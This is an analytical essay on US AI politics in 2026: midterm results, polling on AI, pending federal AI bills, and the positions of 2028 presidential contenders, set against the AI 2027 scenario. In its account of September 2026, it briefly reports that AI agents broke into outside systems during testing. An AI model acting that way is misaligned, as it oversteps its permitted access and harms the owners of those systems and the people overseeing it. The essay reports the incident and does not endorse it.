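The winners don't agree on what to do. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes a party insider as saying, "There is no plan." It describes progressives who want moratoriums and worker protections, business-friendly Democrats who prefer milder versions of these, others who would start with disclosure rules that some states already have, and a group that wants independent audits and limits on chip exports.

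Three larger proposals were before Congress by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so none meets Leading the Future's main demand.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
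- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce these bills in the next one. The bills would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and even with their gains, the Democrats are far short of that.

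The vote may not have caused much of this. Trahan's bill revises an earlier one, and another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, already had sponsors in October. Members of Congress had been reacting to the Hugging Face hack since July. *Another Repudiation Election* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) explains the result as a verdict on Trump, without relying on AI as a cause.

Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in a Times/Siena poll where people could name any issue, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important one for their vote. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. NBC's question mentioned the subject, so it probably overstates how much voters had thought about it beforehand. But the Times/Siena question can't detect a voter who is angry about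 electricity bills and blames a data centre.

Campaign professionals behaved as if AI influenced votes. The Democrats' House campaign committee publishes suggested messages that outside groups can legally copy, and its messages for almost half of the key battleground races mentioned AI or data centres. Technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects by Democratic advertising spending, ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their own links to data centres.

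This is some evidence of anticipatory influence, the effect an election has before anyone votes. Late in the campaign, Leading the Future itself gave $200,000 in support to Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Republicans have also started to adjust for the next election. Two days after the vote, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that the party should write Trump's AI accord into law to win the issue by 2028.

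### How the scenarios compare

AI 2027 skips the 2026 midterms, and its presidential campaign has no super PACs. In its scenario, OpenBrain's rivals ask for regulation because they are losing. In reality, Anthropic is one of the leading companies, and it paid for the campaign to regulate companies like itself. A government that wanted to slow AI down would therefore have at least one powerful ally in the industry, unlike the President in AI 2027. But opponents can easily dismiss AI safety money backed by a company as commercial rivalry, as Lasher did in his victory speech.

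Laine's history of the future covers these midterms and depicts AI as a minor issue in them. That fits the Times/Siena poll, but the discontent it describes comes from young programmers, whereas the voters who mattered in 2026 were often people who didn't want a data centre nearby. Scenario writers have paid far more attention to who loses a job than to who lives near a data centre, even though it is the data centres that voters can refuse.

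The scenarios also mostly ignore what a change of party in Congress could do. The new Congress will sit from January 2027, so if the AI Futures Project's latest dates are right, it will be in office when companies build a superhuman AI researcher, while the next president may take office after that. If the decision is still open, the midterms were therefore better timed than the 2028 election will be. Legislation could still take effect too slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029.

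The two leading candidates in New York's 12th district did not meet the condition that candidates differ, because both supported the same law. That was hardly undemocratic, since Democratic voters there seem to want regulation. But as a result, the choice between the front-runners mattered least for AI in the year's most expensive AI contest.

Voters also often lacked the information to judge the spending. Some of Leading the Future's ads against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company, because of its work for the immigration agency ICE. Viewers could easily have missed that the sponsors' real objection was to an AI safety law. In 2028 the sponsors could do the same to a presidential candidate, using better AI to write and produce the ads.

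Control is the weakest point, because voters who wanted AI regulated elected many people who had promised it, but those people will share power for two years with a president who can veto whatever they pass. The industry's money damaged the fairness of the contest less than its critics had feared. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and their executives and investors, and warned that spending on this scale can determine who is able to run. In 2026 that money was largely split between two opposing sides, and the public disliked the industry. A presidential primary in which every AI company backed the same candidate would be a harder test of fairness, and under AI 2027's timetable the companies would have far more money by then.

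## What voters ask for and what the 2028 contenders propose

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a net approval of −35% in July 2027, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem that October. Surveys from 2026 suggest that the first figure was a reasonable guess, but that the share of Americans naming AI is still far below 20%.

### Disliked, but seldom the deciding issue

No real company dominates AI as OpenBrain does, so the nearest comparisons are polls on AI in general and on the president's handling of it. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken from 27 February to 3 March 2026, in which 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively, a net rating of −20. The voters also thought, by 57% to 34%, that AI's costs outweigh its benefits.

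Americans rate Donald Trump's handling of AI lower than AI itself. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*) and 67% disapproved (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), a net rating of −36. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, found 19% approving and 52% disapproving, a net rating of −33.

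The two net ratings nearly match, but the second poll offered "not sure" as an answer, which 29% of all respondents and 42% of Republicans chose. Many of the voters a Republican nominee most needs haven't made up their minds about the president's AI policy, so a new candidate could probably change that policy without much backlash.

Most voters don't trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's best interests, according to Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*. But 60% of the electorate, and 65% of swing voters, think AI executives who warn about their own products are telling the truth, according to a poll cited by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*. OpenBrain's leaders mostly keep their worries to themselves, so the scenario doesn't show whether voters who distrust them would believe their warnings.

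The 20% figure in *AI 2027* refers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. When Reuters/Ipsos asked almost the same question in late October 2026, only 3% of voters answered AI, as Hashim and colleagues reported. In that month's Times/Siena poll, the economy came first with 22%, and AI and data centres tied for 19th place. So *AI 2027* is probably right that 20% would put AI at or near the top of such a list.

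Events in September 2026 partly tested how the public would react to a leak like the one in the scenario. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) reports that his post had 176 million views and that within a day at least 22 elected politicians, all but three of them Democrats, had responded with calls for legislation. Later that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during testing, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

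Politicians therefore reacted much as they do in *AI 2027*, where the opposition party is the most alarmed. Voters' priorities did not shift to match, since the poll that found 3% was taken seven weeks later. A larger shock could still raise the share to 20%. The share of Americans who named the coronavirus in Gallup's poll rose from 13% in March 2020 to 45% in April, but by then the virus had closed schools and offices. The scenario has no mass unemployment when AI reaches 20%, so a frightening memo would have to cause most of the rise.

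Surveys on AI are easy to misread because they measure both opinion, which is the side of an issue a person takes, and salience, which is how much the issue matters to that person when they vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, measured both among 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction. They were hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority.

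Some of them may have said "likely" without much thought. Others may believe it but think politicians can do nothing about it. This second group could become important if a candidate offered them something specific.

The wording of a poll question can make AI look much more important to voters. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, published on Election Day, in which 42% of registered voters called limiting the construction of AI data centres very important or their most important issue. That is 14 times the share who had volunteered AI as the top problem to the same pollster. Similarly, in a survey described by Harbath in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% of voters said it is essential or important for 2028 candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, but few people would tell an interviewer that a plan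 to protect jobs is unimportant.

An issue can hurt politicians even if few voters rank it first. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, says politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues point out that guns and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet single-issue voters can swing elections on them. If 3% of voters cared most about AI and mostly agreed with one another, they could easily decide a close state, but the polls don't show how united the 3% are.

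### How wording about China changes the answer

In December 2026 Transformer published a series about the next presidential election, including a poll whose main finding was that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters think AI is moving too fast. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half oppose companies building superintelligence at all.

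People can support a slowdown in a poll without giving anything up, but the usual argument against one is that China would get ahead. Support falls when pollsters mention China, though by how much depends on what they ask people to give up.

| Question, in paraphrase | Poll | Date (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you put safety or innovation first? | *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
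| Is AI developing too fast? | AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% yes |
| Should rules be stricter, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | Change Research | 3–7 April | Majority yes |
| Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind? | Politico | September | Split |
| Should AI development continue, continue with more safeguards, or pause? | OpenAI's Chris Lehane | By 4 November | 66% continue, 24% pause |

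*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research chose stricter AI rules, even when the question suggested that those rules might hand China the lead. Respondents to a Politico poll were split on slowing down AI, although 63% saw a real possibility that it could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead, but an earlier Politico survey, from May, found them split over whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks (POLITICO, 2026, *Poll*).

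Rules don't necessarily mean slowing down, and people may hope that rules would reduce speed only a little. But these comparisons are rough, because the polls had different samples and took place months apart. A proper test would randomly split one sample in half and ask both halves the same question, with the sentence about China included for only one half.

The AP-NORC poll asked people to rate several goals separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Separate ratings are a less artificial test than a forced choice, since candidates seldom have to say which of two popular goals they would sacrifice. The candidates in *AI 2027* avoid the choice by promising both to win the race and to stay safe.

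Pollsters can also word questions to get a particular result. ITIF, a think tank that generally favours the technology industry, accused Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, of using leading questions and false choices to find out which claims about AI and jobs move voters towards the party. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) called this "optimizing disinformation". That is harsh, because campaigns always test their messages, but such tests are better at showing what a campaign can persuade people of than what they already think. ITIF conceded that the underlying worries about work are real.

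Whether the scenario is right that the public mostly wants AI to stop by March 2028 therefore depends on the poll question. More than half of voters already oppose building superintelligence, but only about a quarter choose a pause when a pollster offers stronger safeguards as an alternative. Candidates will prefer stronger safeguards, since that position lets them agree with nearly all voters.

### Republican contenders

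Vice President JD Vance, the Republican front-runner, distrusts both AI regulation and the companies that ask for it. In February 2025, in his first major speech abroad, he told European leaders in Paris not to burden the technology with rules. According to Stokel-Walker, he set out four priorities: American leadership, little regulation, no ideological censorship by AI systems, and benefits for workers. He expects AI to raise wages and create industries, and says it "will never replace human beings". In September 2026, when AI executives asked for government oversight, he said the request felt like a "Trojan horse" that would let big companies shut out smaller ones.

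Large companies do sometimes use regulation that way, so the suspicion is reasonable. But according to polls, most voters believe the executives' warnings.

Vance is also the contender known to have read *AI 2027*. He said so in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had earlier interviewed Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the scenario's race ending, a frightened China does offer a pause, but the American president turns it down. A year and a half later, Vance was still saying publicly that regulation helps Beijing.

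The vice president in the slowdown ending wins by taking credit for having stopped OpenBrain from building something dangerous. Vance couldn't make that claim today, but the administration has begun taking steps he could cite. On 29 September Trump, who had called the safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, signed an accord on frontier model safety with leading AI executives. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the White House had created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

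China is a weaker subject for Vance than it was a few months ago. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November over his relationship with a woman US officials had identified as a Chinese spy. Beeton cites reporting that the Trump administration had worked to send hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to buyers who supplied China's military. Nvidia's board then reinstated Huang under pressure from Trump, and Vance reportedly helped bring him back. A Democrat could now attack the administration as too soft on China.

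Secretary of State Marco Rubio's record on AI is mostly about foreign policy. As a senator, he pressed for tighter limits on technology sales to China, especially to the telecoms company Huawei. He could present himself as the tougher candidate on chips more easily than Vance could. He may never do so, because he told Vanity Fair in late 2025 that he would support Vance if Vance ran.

Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, disagrees with Trump about state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the federal government to challenge them in court. DeSantis insisted that states could still regulate AI, and proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Floridians and powers for local governments to block data centres. In September 2026 Florida went further than any Democratic state, according to Lau and colleagues, by seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.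 The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, whom DeSantis appointed, used his lawsuit against OpenAI in campaign advertisements.

Two Republican senators who may run are at opposite ends of the party's debate. Ted Cruz of Texas argues that regulation risks America's technological lead, and in 2025 he pushed for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Josh Hawley of Missouri, with a Democratic co-sponsor, proposed in 2025 requiring developers of the most advanced systems to go through an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. Trump's 2024 voters are closer to Hawley. In Politico's May poll, only 13% of them wanted the government to leave AI to the market, while about three in four wanted strict regulation or at least broad principles.

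### Democratic contenders

In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans can't control. None embraced it and almost none criticised it, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to giving an argument, saying that a pause was fine, "but then what?" About half didn't respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg.

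Coxon's resignation two weeks later made it harder for the contenders to stay silent. The next day Newsom, the governor of California, signed two bills that strengthened the state's rules on transparency and independent audits of AI models. On 18 September he ordered officials to speed up a law that provides for independent oversight and "kill switches" that let developers shut their systems down (Colvin 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). Newsom has the longest record of any contender on laws for frontier AI (the most capable models), but it is mixed. He vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024, then signed a milder one in 2025. He leaves office in January 2027, so he won't be able to sign bills during the campaign.

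Jon Ossoff, a senator from Georgia, gave the clearest account of what a president should do. He told a rally in September that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", protect the country against bioterrorism, demand legislation and lead the world towards a treaty on AI. No other leading contender has called so directly for both inspectors and a treaty. His proposal resembles the deal in *AI 2040: Plan A* but leaves out Chinese inspectors in American data centres, the provision an opponent would focus on.

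Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, said on *Meet the Press* that "of course" AI threatens humanity, and he wants federal regulation like that for nuclear power or aviation. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, would create an agency like the ones that regulate those industries and impose criminal penalties on anyone who releases an AI model without certification. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois called for immediate action from Washington and the industry. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wants regulation that lets research continue "in a way that doesn't destroy us". Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania described his state's efforts in a speech and admitted that states have limited power over a global technology.

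Harris's record is mostly from her time as vice president. In London in November 2023, she argued that governments should deal with everyday harms from AI, such as faulty algorithms that deny people medical care, as well as catastrophic ones. As the nominee in 2024, she promised that America, not China, would win the competition for the century. The fictional candidates of 2028 make a similar promise.

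Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has focused on military AI. In 2026 she introduced a bill that would bar AI from launching nuclear weapons and bar the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, is better known for seeking AI investment, and in 2025 he vetoed a bill ordering a study of how data centres affect the state. He might have decided differently after the 2026 midterms.

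Data centres divide Democrats more than AI safety does. Only Khanna and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had supported a pause on new ones by August, to different degrees. Shapiro and Pritzker, who had courted data centres, now criticise irresponsible projects or take away tax breaks. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona opposes them in places that don't want them. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios that this caution was a mistake and asked what would happen if Vance became the first major candidate after Ocasio-Cortez to back a moratorium. Some Republicans had already backed one in the midterms. A Fox News poll found 70% of voters against an AI data centre in their community.

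On jobs, contenders in both parties have proposed far less than the scenarios imagine. The fictional nominees promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job, and in *AI 2040* every adult receives a dividend. Kelly has proposed that AI companies pay into a fund for retraining and infrastructure. Hawley wants companies to report the layoffs that AI causes. Vance says workers should gain but relies on growth to make it happen. Modest proposals make sense while most people still have their jobs. But about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, so contenders will probably promise more.

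### Early efforts to set each party's line

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Writers, donors and legislators are trying to change that before the primaries start.

Transformer's series has an essay on each party's message, and the Democratic one is titled "Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them". The party hasn't agreed on which rules. Before the midterms, Hashim and Irwin wrote that Democrats were putting forward one proposal after another, each meant to become the party's approach, partly because they feared Republicans would pass their own bill before the new Congress arrived. Among Republicans, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for technology, said in October that he supported a kill switch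 for AI models that "go rogue".

The Republican essay, by Representative Nathaniel Moran, argues that Republicans can help America win the AI race safely. Every major candidate in *AI 2027* makes the same promise, and Moran made it two years before the 2028 election.

On 4 November, the day after the midterms, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published an essay on how candidates should talk about AI. In *2028* (Lehane, 2026), he argues that AI will be the number-one issue and that the winner will offer a "third path" between letting AI advance without speed limits and leaving it to "a self-appointed elite". The elite is probably the safety-minded people at rival companies, though he doesn't name them. He compares 2028 with 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt offered the New Deal.

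The extremes Lehane chose suit his employer, OpenAI, which would lose a great deal from a pause. They leave out stopping, although 24% of voters in his own polling favour a pause. In the same polling, 53% wanted development to continue with stronger safeguards, which would suit OpenAI if the safeguards were mild but would be a slowdown if they were strict. His historical example also supports his case less than he suggests. Roosevelt's 1932 platform promised to balance the budget and cut the cost of government by a quarter, so voters got a New Deal that they had heard little about. If that happened with AI, voters would elect a president without choosing an AI policy.

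He expects voters to become friendlier to AI as they use it more, because regular users trust it more than other people do. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it. Young adults are a counterexample to his theory. AP-NORC has found that they lead in adopting AI, yet Stokel-Walker cites a Pew report from August 2026 in which they are increasingly wary of it and worried about their jobs.

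### The odds of a candidate running on a pause

*Will an American presidential candidate in 2028 run on a platform*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, covers platforms that include nationalising or pausing AGI. In April 2025 the market put the chance at 16%. Only 18 people had traded on it, using play money, so the figure is closer to a small group's opinion than to a market price.

Under the rules, a candidate is anyone who appears in one primary debate of either main party or polls above 3% in two reputable general-election polls after 1 January 2028. The platform requirement is stricter. The candidate must regularly call for government ownership or control of AGI development, or for a pause on it until it is safe. Requiring government approval before a company releases a model doesn't count, so Khanna's certification plan would not be enough, and neither would Ossoff's proposed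 inspectors.

This question would probably resolve as no in the fictional primaries of *AI 2027*, where all the candidates want to win the AI race, but it would resolve as yes in the campaign of *AI 2040*, where candidates debate pauses and government takeovers. It is therefore a fair test of which scenario has the more realistic campaign.

The chance now looks a good deal higher than 16%, a price from before the Hugging Face hack, Coxon's resignation, the companies' own calls for a slowdown and El-Sayed's Senate win in Michigan. With perhaps 20 Democrats in the race and a quarter of the electorate in favour of a pause, an obscure candidate would have good reason to adopt the idea, and one such candidate on a debate stage would be enough to settle the question. That would be much weaker evidence about the nominees, who will be trying to win over the other three quarters.

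### Where the contenders differ and what takeoff would leave of it

The real contenders disagree more than the fictional ones do. They disagree about the facts. Buttigieg says that AI threatens humanity, while Vance suspects that such warnings are a trick by the companies. They also disagree about who should make the rules, though not strictly by party, since DeSantis sides with California against the White House. An election between Ossoff and Vance would give voters a clearer choice about AI than either ending of *AI 2027* does.

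In practice the gap is narrower than the speeches suggest. One of the bills before Congress would require approval before developers release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But Trump, who has described himself as "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs", relies on executive power and voluntary agreements, so his successor could drop the approach on the first day.

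The differences matter during takeoff only if a proposal affects the AI systems that are automating research, which companies may use for months before releasing anything.

| Proposal | Contenders who back it | What it would affect during takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Certification before release | Khanna | Products on sale, but not models that a company uses only for its own research |
| Independent audits and kill switches | Newsom, through state law | Developers under California law, if the audits cover internal use |
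| Inspectors in the leading labs | Ossoff | Internal models as well |
| An AI treaty | Ossoff | Chinese developers too, if China agrees and allows checks |
| A pause on new data centres | Ocasio-Cortez, Khanna | Future computing power, but not chips already running |
| As little regulation as possible | Vance | Nothing |

The data-centre pause is the most popular of these ideas locally, though some voters support it because of their electricity bills rather than to slow AI. Its effect on takeoff depends on whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, in which case a building ban in 2029 would do almost nothing to slow it. Erdil doubts this. If he is right, new data centres would be essential, and the ban could slow AI more than any licence.

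Inspectors and a treaty would affect takeoff more directly, but work on them would have to start in time. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that some people expect AI that can train its own successors as early as the summer of 2027, 18 months before the next inauguration. Of the contenders, only Vance and Rubio hold federal executive office, and they could press for inspections or talks with Beijing now. Ossoff, Khanna and the other legislators can write bills and hold hearings in a Congress that their party will control from January, though Trump can veto what they pass.
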